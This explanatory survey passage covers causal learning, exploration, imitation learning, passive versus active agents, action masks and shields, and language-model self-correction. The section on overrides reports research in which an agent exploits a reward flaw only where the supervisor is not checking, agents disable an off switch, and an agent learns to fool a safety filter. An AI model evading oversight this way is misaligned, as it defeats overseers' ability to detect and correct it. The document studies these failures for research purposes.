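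The fewer settings an experimenter can change at once, the more experiments they may need. With 16 variables, an experimenter who can change any number of settings at once needs 5 experiments in the worst case, while someone limited to four at a time needs 7 and someone limited to one needs 15. All three can find the complete answer. But if an operator forbids changes to a particular setting, no number of experiments on the other settings is guaranteed to show what that one affects.

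Each "experiment" here includes as many trials as it takes to establish which variables are independent, so the number of trials is higher than the number of experiments. The calculation also assumes that there are no feedback loops and no hidden common causes. A hidden cause could lead to the wrong conclusion even in the flag example. Someone who randomised F, saw no effect on S and knew from the log that the two were related would conclude that S causes F, when the load might cause both.

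Passive data can sometimes reveal the direction of a cause. Suppose that either a full disk or a network fault can raise the flag, and that the two faults are otherwise unrelated. Among the hours when the flag is on, a healthy disk makes a network fault more likely, because something must have raised the flag. Since the two faults are independent overall but related when the flag is on, an observer can infer that they cause the flag rather than the reverse. This pattern never appears in Eberhardt and colleagues' worst case, where every variable has a direct link to every other.

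### Coping with a changed system

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent needs causal knowledge, not just good predictions, to cope with a wide range of changes. They measure *regret*, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible one. If an agent keeps its regret low after every change in a large set, including changes to each variable in the environment, someone could reconstruct an approximate causal model from its choices alone. The model is more accurate when regret is lower, and exact when regret is zero.

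In the flag example, suppose the agent decides each hour whether to warn customers about delays, and a warning is worthwhile if the chance of slowness exceeds 60%. While the flag works normally, the agent can simply warn whenever it is on. Then the engineers announce that they will keep the flag on all day for a test. The agent should still warn customers if F causes S, because the chance of slowness is then 80%, but not if S causes F, because the chance is then 50%. An agent that chooses correctly in this and many similar cases must have the causal direction somewhere in its policy. In their proof, Richens and Everitt recover such information by varying the changes and finding the points where the agent's best choice switches.

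The result holds however the agent was trained, so it limits what any training method can achieve with data that don't determine the causal structure. The agent doesn't need to have done the experiments itself. The theorems cover only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as whether to issue a warning. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do, such as repairing the service, but have not proved it.

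### Mistaking a guess for evidence

A system that has learned only by watching experts can fail in a way that makes its own errors harder to detect. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). It affects sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. In their simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is, so the box the expert opens in those records always contains the prize.

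Now the model has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats the choice like any other item in the series, it will infer that the prize is in box 1, because in the records only someone who knew that would have opened it. It predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%. The remedy is to treat its own choice as an intervention:

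$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{choose 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{choose 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The model may learn from what it finds in the box, but not from the fact that it opened it.

Opening the box corrects this error immediately, but noisy feedback may not. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that paid out 75% of the time and four that paid out 25% of the time. The expert in the model's records knew which machine was best, but chose it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. In one run of 20 rounds, a model that counted its own choices as evidence played machine 3 in 19 rounds, although machine 1 was the best and machine 3 paid out only five times.

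Losing didn't help because choosing a machine counted more strongly in its favour than losing counted against it. Choosing machine 3 counted as 6 to 1 evidence (0.6/0.1) that it was the best rather than, say, machine 1, and losing on it counted 3 to 1 against. Choosing the machine and losing therefore doubled the odds in its favour. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of this version, two of which settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it found the best one.

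The same thing could happen with the date function. In the agent's training data, the engineers who wrote "leap-day subscriptions renew on 1 March" had usually read the contract, so the sentence was good evidence about the contract. But if the agent writes that sentence as a guess and reads it again later, it could mistake its own guess for confirmation. Ortega and colleagues point out that if a model's output enters its next training set, retraining on it will only strengthen the model's existing biases.

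They propose correcting the fault during training with *counterfactual teaching*. The model predicts what the expert will do and acts on that prediction. The expert, who can see the hidden facts, reveals what the right action would have been, and training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. The model's action still determines what happens next, so the model learns to deal with situations that its own mistakes create.

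This needs an expert who can respond to what the model has just done. Even unlimited recordings aren't enough in general, because when the model departs from a recording, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because its expert may have known different hidden facts. The problem is small, however, when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For example, an agent that has read the contract in its files has less reason to treat its own guess as a clue.

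### Learning to experiment from records

An agent can also learn from records how to find things out. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent purely by imitation and then let it experiment in systems it had never seen. Each system had five variables with randomly chosen causal links. In the records, an expert first changed each variable in turn and observed the results, then used what it had learned to maximize one chosen variable.

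In the training data, D never affected E, directly or indirectly, whereas in the test systems the main influence on E ran through D. An agent that had only memorised the usual links would choose badly in these tests, but this agent came close to the best possible score. It matched the expert's choices much more often than four simpler rules did, including one that relied on correlations and one that repeated whichever earlier change had made the target largest. In a version with ten variables, of which five mattered in any one round, the agent also learned to experiment only on the relevant ones, even in combinations it had never encountered.

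The agent still needed to act when it met a new system. Lampinen and colleagues trained and tested one version that could only watch the variables and another that skipped the first phase. The version that watched did better than the one that skipped the phase, but both did much worse than the one that could intervene. The agent also needed variety in its training records, which originally covered 1,277 causal structures. With 428, it coped less well with new structures, and with 195 it did poorly.

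The apparent conflict between these results and Ortega and colleagues' warning about recordings comes from a difference between the experts. The expert with the boxes had private knowledge of the prize, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' expert learned how each system worked through experiments that appear in the record. An agent that copies those experiments sees the same kind of evidence before it has to choose, so little of what the expert knew is hidden from it. For training agents on recordings, a record of an expert investigating a fault should therefore be more useful than one of an expert who already knew the answer.

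Explanations also helped in another task, where an agent had to work out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. In some training data, the rewarded object was unique in all three respects, so the agent could not tell which one mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape went on to choose by shape, and the same held for colour and texture. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, received four worked examples in which two of the three features had mattered. It could then handle cases where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

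Pearl has argued that a system that only optimises some property of observed data remains at the level of association and can't reason about actions. Lampinen and colleagues answer that text describes many interventions by other people, for example in scientific papers and accounts of debugging, and that reading about an experiment doesn't turn its results into mere observations. They still expect agents that also learn from their own actions to be more robust than passively trained ones. Their tests used small systems with no feedback loops and only a few possible experiments.

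Results from related tasks are less encouraging. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes 2022 tests, using machines like Samiei and colleagues', in which imitation-trained agents learned the causal structures in their training data but failed on new ones. In 2025 tests, language-model agents reliably found rules in which any one object was enough but failed on rules that required several together. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), language models still struggle to plan long sequences of experiments. Passive training can therefore teach an agent to experiment, but it is not guaranteed to.

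### Errors that passive data cannot reveal

Some errors stay hidden only because the event that would reveal them hasn't happened yet. Even if nobody tests how a date function handles leap days, the logs for 29 February 2028 will show what it does. More logs of the same kind will reveal such errors, though perhaps only after they have affected customers.

No amount of passive data can reveal an error if the mistaken belief and the truth give the same probability to everything in the records. An agent can be wrong in this way about the direction of a cause, about a hidden common cause, or about the effect of a change that nobody has made, if known causes don't determine that effect. It then needs a different kind of record, such as a report of someone setting the flag, or the monitor's source code, which may show what turns the flag on. An agent with read access can use either. It needs to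 act, or ask someone else to, only when nobody has done the relevant experiment on a system enough like its own.

An agent that has thought of both explanations can at least recognize that the log doesn't show which is correct, as Bengio and colleagues' Predictor should. An agent that has thought only of "F causes S" will predict slowness whenever the flag is on and be right 80% of the time. It would be right just as often if F did cause S, so its record of successes and failures gives it no reason to check.

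## What limited exploration during training leaves uncorrected

A learner that can act may still keep a false belief, because it chooses which actions to try again. If an action turns out badly once, the learner may drop it before finding out how good it is.

### One failure and no second try

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions at every step. Action A pays 0.5 points for certain. Action B pays 1 point with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The learner knows what A pays but starts with a uniform prior for B, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, its estimate of B's success rate is

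$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The learner's estimate for B starts at 1/2, equal to A's, and it tries B first. With probability 0.2 the try fails and the estimate drops to 1/3. A *greedy* learner always picks the action with the highest current estimate, so it switches to A and never returns. From then on it loses an average of 0.3 points a step, and it sees no sign of its error because A gives exactly the reward it expects.

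A success on the first try reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If ties go to B, a greedy learner abandons B as soon as B's failures outnumber its successes, which eventually happens with probability 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

Now suppose the learner first tries B twenty times in a sandbox, a copy of the environment where failures do no harm. It will wrongly reject B only if nine or fewer trials succeed, which has a probability of about 0.06%. Twenty trials are enough because B is much better than A. If B succeeded 55% of the time, the learner would still have about a 25% chance of rejecting it after twenty trials. The sandbox also has to be accurate. If B succeeded 80% of the time in reality but only 40% in the sandbox, the learner would reject it about 76% of the time, and more trials would make rejection more likely.

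For the subscription agent, A might be handing over a patch unchecked, and B might be running tests first. If the first few test runs in training happen to time out, greedy training could produce an agent that is allowed to run tests but seldom does.

### Incomplete learning

Statisticians call this kind of choice a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine. The learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the payoff of the one it picked. Economists studied the same problem for sellers who don't know how demand depends on price. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller with a finite list of prices. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may fail to learn the true demand.

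This can happen with the two actions. Suppose the learner plans perfectly, but each step counts three quarters as much as the one before, so all future steps together count three times as much as the present one. After B's first failure, trying it again gives up 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of a point on average. Even if that try revealed B's exact success rate, the knowledge would add an average of 1/24 of a point to each later step, or 1/8 in total, which is less than the 1/6 given up. Given what it knows, the learner is therefore right to abandon B for good, even though B is the better action. A learner that gave enough weight to future steps should try B again.

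Harrison and colleagues studied a *myopic* seller, who always sets the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. In one example, a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. Both formulas give 50% at a price of 1, so the seller can't tell from sales at that price which formula is right, just as no one could tell from the fault flag's log which of its two explanations was right. A seller who gives the second formula a two-thirds chance will set this price. The seller's belief then never changes, although the best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who avoids uninformative prices learns the truth exponentially fast. Two modified versions of the myopic policy kept the total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers came.

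*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when a greedy learner can get stuck. This happens when there is a *decoy*, another possible world in which some inferior action would be the best one and would have the same average reward as it does in reality. In the example, a world where B succeeds 30% of the time is a decoy, because A would then be the best action and its average reward would still be 0.5. If the learner knew that the two average rewards add up to 1.3, there would be no decoy, because it could work out from trying only A that B's average reward is 0.8.

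So background knowledge can replace exploration only if it rules out every decoy. Slivkins and colleagues find that it usually doesn't in standard bandit problems. Their theorem guarantees only that the chance of getting stuck is above zero, so that chance may be very small. However, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that, in ordinary bandit problems, greedy learners fail with substantial probability even when they start with many samples of each action.

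### Why low estimates last longer

A learner that overestimates an action will choose it, get a worse result than expected and lower the estimate, but one that underestimates an action will avoid it and so keep the low estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect* and argued that it can make people and organisations look averse to risk and novelty when they are only repeating what has worked.

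The bias also arises when a learner samples a poor-looking option less often instead of avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The ten extra payoffs tend to correct most of an initial overestimate, but a single extra payoff corrects much less of an underestimate. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of them are below zero.

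Careful updating only partly solves the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of each sample, have no bias on average. But if they take more samples after a good start, most of them still end up with estimates that are too low in a standard case with bell-shaped distributions, while a minority end up with estimates that are too high. For all these learners, the bias disappears as samples accumulate, so a restriction that stops exploration early would preserve it.

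Exploring longer also has a disadvantage. Denrell and March note that slower or less precise adaptation makes a learner less likely to reject good alternatives too soon, but more likely to persist with poor ones.

### Copying an expert

Developers can avoid trial and error by training a system to imitate an expert. But after one mistake, the system may face a situation that the expert's records don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

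Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a limit on this damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the learner's average error rate in the situations the expert meets, T the number of steps in a task, and J the total expected cost, where no single step costs more than 1. Then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

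For a task of 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the extra cost is at most 25. The worst case occurs when all the errors fall on the first step and the learner never recovers. The learner then goes wrong in half of its runs, which still averages 1% over 50 steps, and each of those runs adds 50. If the errors are spread evenly and the learner never recovers, the extra cost is about 11.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation). The developers first train the learner on the expert's runs, then let the learner perform the task. The expert states the right action for each situation the learner reached, including those it reached by mistake. The developers add these answers to the dataset, retrain the learner on everything collected so far, and repeat the cycle. Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching, described in the previous section, also relies on an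 expert who responds to the learner's mistakes.

With DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the main term for the same task is 0.5 instead of 25. The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because its ε is the error rate of the best available policy in the situations the learners reached, which may be harder than those the expert reaches.

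The improvement also depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the subscription agent writes a wrong date on a copy of the code, an expert can fix it in the next step, so u is small. If it deletes the customer records without a backup, every later step may fail. Then u can be as large as T, and DAgger no longer guarantees an improvement. The method also needs an expert available throughout training and somewhere the learner can make mistakes.

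Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can do much better than the older analysis suggested. They changed the measure of error to the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. For a finite set Π of candidate policies and n recorded runs, the bounds on the extra cost are, leaving out constants,

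$$\underbrace{T^2\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}_{\text{older analysis}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{T\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}_{\text{logarithmic loss}}$$

If log|Π|/n is 0.01 and T is 50, these are again 25 and 0.5, but now without any corrective data.

The better bound holds only if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the candidate policies include the expert's, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, the squared term returns. The squared term can also return if the expert acts partly at random, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly DAgger's sense. The candidate policies can't include the expert's if the expert relies on something the learner can't observe, like the location of the prize in Ortega and colleagues' boxes.

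Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After they put scores on a common scale, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with longer tasks. They still expect interaction with an expert to help in practice, for instance through exploration. Their result weakens the claim that imitation without corrective data must fail on long tasks. However, their new bound limits the average damage from mistakes and doesn't imply that the learner can recover from a particular mistake.

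### Two learners, one stream of experience

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only that kitten developed normal vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment on neural networks that learn to play Atari games. An active agent played and learned from the results. A passive agent, with the same design but different random starting values, trained on the same data in the same order and played only when the researchers measured its performance.

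The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps of training, the two ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of game states, averaged over 57 games. Not all of these differences mattered, and the passive agent did comparatively well in Pong, where many actions have no lasting consequences.

In a stricter version, the researchers trained one agent normally, copied it, and froze the original. The copy then continued training passively, on games that the frozen original played. Although the copy started out as skilled as the original, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

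Ostrovski and colleagues trace the main problem to actions that the active agent seldom took. The data contain few examples of these actions, so the network estimates their values from other actions, and some estimates are too high. An active agent that overestimates an action soon tries it and corrects the estimate. The passive agent keeps its high estimate and acts on it when it plays. This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, in which an agent that chooses its own actions leaves low estimates uncorrected. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. It did better when the active agent took more random actions, because the data then covered more of the alternatives.

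The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did.

Later researchers repeated the experiment with other methods. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found that the passive agent still lagged with two different training algorithms, and that its network had a lower rank, meaning that it represented game states with fewer independent features. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested agents that learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what each action will lead to, and then practise inside it. Passive agents can practise this way without limit, but across 31 tasks, mostly simulated robotics, they generally still did worse, though some kept up.

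In a maze, for example, only the active agent reached the goal. The training data included 650 visits to a typical point on its final route, but only 37 to a typical point on the route of the passive agent that received the data in the same order. The passive agent had wandered into places its world model had little data on, and its predictions there led it further astray. Giving passive agents the active agent's world model reduced the gap in some tasks but did not remove it, so part of the gap came from how they chose actions.

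Chen and colleagues found that passive agents largely recovered the active agents' performance with even less of their own data, about 10%, collected at regular intervals. When an agent could collect data only if its world model predicted the agent's test runs unusually badly, an average of 5.67% gave similar results. That figure excludes the test runs, which also took place in the environment.

Passive agents also did worse when they learned only from records of expert play than when the records included an agent's early mistakes. Data from an agent that sought surprises helped, but on hard tasks too much of it was irrelevant, and a mixture of task-directed and exploratory data worked better. Like Lampinen and colleagues' results, these findings support using records of exploration, and they suggest that those records should include mistakes.

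These experiments used networks that learn from rewards in games and simulated robots, so the percentages may not apply to coding agents.

### Masks and shields

When developers do allow exploration in training, they often bar particular actions. An *action mask* removes barred actions from the agent's choices. If π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to action a in situation s, the probability of taking that action under the mask is

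$$P(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \text{ is allowed in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where Z is the total probability of the allowed actions. Suppose the subscription agent's policy gives a 60% chance to charging a live card, 30% to trying the renewal on a copy and 10% to asking a person. With live charges masked, the other two chances become 75% and 25%. A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action the agent selects and blocks or replaces any that would break a safety rule.

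Neither method by itself teaches the agent why an action is barred. Under a permanent mask, the agent never observes what a live charge does, so its estimate for that action stays where it started or shifts as the network generalises from other actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that several learning algorithms settle on stable values, but only if every action keeps occurring in every situation. They point out that random exploration can't guarantee this when something overrides the agent's choices. If an operator later lifts the mask, the agent may charge a card at the first opportunity, much as the passive game players chose rarely seen actions they had overestimated.

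When a shield replaces an agent's action, what the agent learns depends on what enters the training data. If the data contain only the replacement action and its result, the agent learns about the replacement. If the shield also subtracts points, the agent learns to avoid blocked actions. But the penalty is the same whether the rule prevents double charging or contains a typo, so the agent can't detect a mistaken rule or apply a sound one to a new case. To learn the reason for a rule, it needs other evidence, such as a simulator that shows the harm, a record of someone else's accident, or an explanation.

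An agent may also learn to get around the restriction. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment in which a trained network filtered out dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the network.

### Algorithms that ignore an override and algorithms that adapt

Langlois and Everitt model any interference with an agent's choices, including masks, human overrides and faulty motors, as a rule that turns the agent's policy into the actions that are carried out. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws their diagram to show that the agent sees the current situation when it decides, but not the interference.

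How an agent responds depends on how its algorithm estimates the future. *Q-learning* keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action in each situation. After action a earns reward R and leads to situation s′, it moves that value towards

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where γ is the weight given to the future. The maximum assumes that the agent will be able to take the best next action, even if a supervisor always blocks it. Q-learning therefore ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody interfered. *Virtual Sarsa* uses the next action that the agent's own policy selects, and it also ignores the override. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that really happened, so it allows for future overrides, though not for an override of the present choice. *Evolution strategies* try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. They adapt to overrides of every kind.

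Langlois and Everitt tested all four in a small environment with a supervisor. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it is put in the other one. Doing the task honestly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before any real task, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The average scores below follow from these rules.

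| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| An honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Works honestly | Works honestly | 1.8 |

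Evolution strategies scored highest by behaving well only where the supervisor was watching. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. People can then correct the reward, although the agent never corrects itself.

An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides is at a disadvantage in correcting itself, because it also ignores damage to its own ability to act. Both change its actions in the same way. In one test, an agent could disable an off switch that sometimes stopped it. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not disable the off switch but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

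Designers can separate the two cases if they know in advance which changes are overrides and which are faults. For a fault, they can record the action the agent selected rather than the one it took. Q-learning then treats the random moves as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. These proofs and tests cover small problems in which the algorithm can list every situation, so they are weaker evidence about agents built on language models.

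### When exploration is fatal

The examples so far suggest that more exploration is better, but much of the theory behind that view assumes that a learner can get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and reached a much bleaker result.

Cohen and colleagues consider agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any environment a computer program could describe, the agent eventually does as well as possible from its current situation. This is a fairly weak requirement, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as it can there. Their theorem also assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become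 inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer gets recurring chances to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer harm itself.

The proof starts from the fact that the agent can never rule out a world identical to its own except that trying some course of action one more time leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that stopped trying that course of action would fail in that world, so an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. If one course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and at most about 0.004% after 1,000.

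The theorem applies to agents that keep exploring until they are certain to find the best course in every computable world, so it does not show that all exploration is fatal. An agent with a more modest aim can stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent that does. One action always earns half a point, and another earns nothing until some unknown time, after which it earns 1 point. The agent begins with a 50% belief that the second action will never earn anything. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, the belief rises to 102/103, and another try is no longer worth the half point it would give up. The action might start earning points at step 101, and the agent would never find out. Incomplete learning of this kind can be a reasonable way to stay safe.

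In the two-action example, suppose each live try of B also has a 1% chance of destroying the learner. After twenty live trials, a surviving learner would still be very unlikely to reject B wrongly, but the trials would have an 18% chance of destroying the learner. Twenty trials in a sandbox would provide the same information about B's payoff without that risk, and might also reveal the danger if the sandbox reproduced it. Where no adequate sandbox exists, Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent leave exploration to a mentor whom its developers trust to avoid disasters.

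## Whether reasoning alone can find errors

Without a mentor, a sandbox or a test to provide outside information, a language model has only the text in its context and what it learned in training. In 2023, researchers found that models corrected themselves poorly under these conditions. Newer models do much better, though mainly on certain kinds of problem.

### The 2023 experiments

By 2023 several research groups had reported that language models improved their answers when asked to review them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains came from hidden feedback. In the experiments they re-examined, a model answered a question, criticised its answer and answered again. Before each new round, a program compared the latest answer with the correct one and stopped if they matched.

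Under that rule the model revises only wrong answers, so its score can't fall. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would have done nearly as well. Each question has five options, so two different guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers on average and raise the score to 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues then removed the rule and let the model decide whether to keep its answer. GSM8K, the other test below, is a set of school math problems.

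| Model and test | First answer | Up to two reviews, stopping at the right answer | Two reviews, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct one with an incorrect one than the reverse. The sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA probably came from the prompt. The wrong options often look plausible, and a model prompted to look for problems in its answer may switch to one of those options.

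Reviewing an answer also takes more computing than answering once, so a fair test compares it with another method that uses the same amount. Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to GSM8K problems. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested models' ability to find errors separately from their ability to fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to puzzles such as sorting words or keeping track of swapped objects, and marked the first faulty step in each, if there was one. For four of the five kinds of puzzle, people without special expertise did the marking, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, picked the right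 step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, only 52.87% of the time.

For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues deleted the faulty step, had PaLM 2 write a different one and let it finish from there. On the swapped-object puzzles, this fixed 43.9% of the wrong answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. Deleting a random step instead fixed 20.4% of the wrong answers, so nearly half of the repairs might have come from trying again. The model also received more than a location, because an instruction to replace a step implies that the step was wrong.

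*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested whether seeing the correct solution helped models recover from verified errors on hard mathematics problems. Their recovery rate was 60 to 70 percentage points higher than that of models shown a solution to a different problem.

The unrelated solution did not help, so extra text alone made no difference. But a full solution contains the answer, so this test shows that models can use help, which is easier than working out a fix alone.

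### Training a model to correct itself

A model that has only learned to imitate finished text gets little practice at correcting itself. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SCoRe, a method that gives a model this practice through reinforcement learning. The model answers a problem and then tries again without being told whether its first answer was right. A program scores both attempts against the correct answer.

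Plain rewards for right answers would not teach correction, because the model could do just as well by giving its best answer first and repeating it. SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards better second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. The second trains both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second answer is

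$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, for example, repairing a wrong answer earns 3 points and repeating a right one earns 1, while spoiling a right answer loses 2.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, learned to correct itself without a separate second attempt. In training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the attempts that score above the group's average become more likely. If right attempts score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so before any rescaling each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. When a right attempt includes a recheck such as "Wait, 2028 is a leap year", training makes the recheck more likely along with everything else in the attempt, without anyone having to label it as a correction.

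*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a more explicit approach, in which the model explores a tree of possible steps and developers turn these searches into training examples that include backtracking from dead ends.

All three methods rely on external feedback, but during training rather than deployment. This feedback gives a model the kind of evaluation that Sutton finds missing in pure imitators. Relying on it also means that models get most of this practice on problems whose answers a program can check.

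### Recovery from planted errors

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested self-correction by planting errors in models' solutions. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, then inserted a mistake, such as changing an overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay. The first model continued as though it had written the altered text, with no hint that anything was wrong. In another condition, the altered opening came from a different model. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems solved.

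| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |

Five of the seven models solved the same share of ordinary problems, give or take six points, but their recovery rates ranged from 12% to 89%. A high score on ordinary problems is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can correct itself. On harder competition problems, R1 scored 90.0% with a planted error and 91.9% without one.

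Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 are not reasoning models, but still recovered on about 40% of problems. Silver and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies an ability that strong models already have. QwQ, a reasoning model, did much worse after an opening in another model's style, but R1 did not. QwQ's checking therefore seems to have depended partly on a familiar writing style.

These errors may have been easier to find than a model's own. The original problem was still available to the model, and many of the planted mistakes directly contradicted it. A model that has misread a problem may misread it the same way when it checks. The study also counted correct final answers, which a model can sometimes reach by ignoring what it has written. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to test for this by ending the reasoning immediately after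 the planted error and checking whether the answer is still correct.

### Problems a model can check and facts it cannot

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models to review their own answers without outside help. One test used logic puzzles in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. Another test used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which calls for expert knowledge. The table gives the share of all answers that the models changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

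| Model | Puzzles repaired | Puzzles spoiled | Expert questions repaired | Expert questions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
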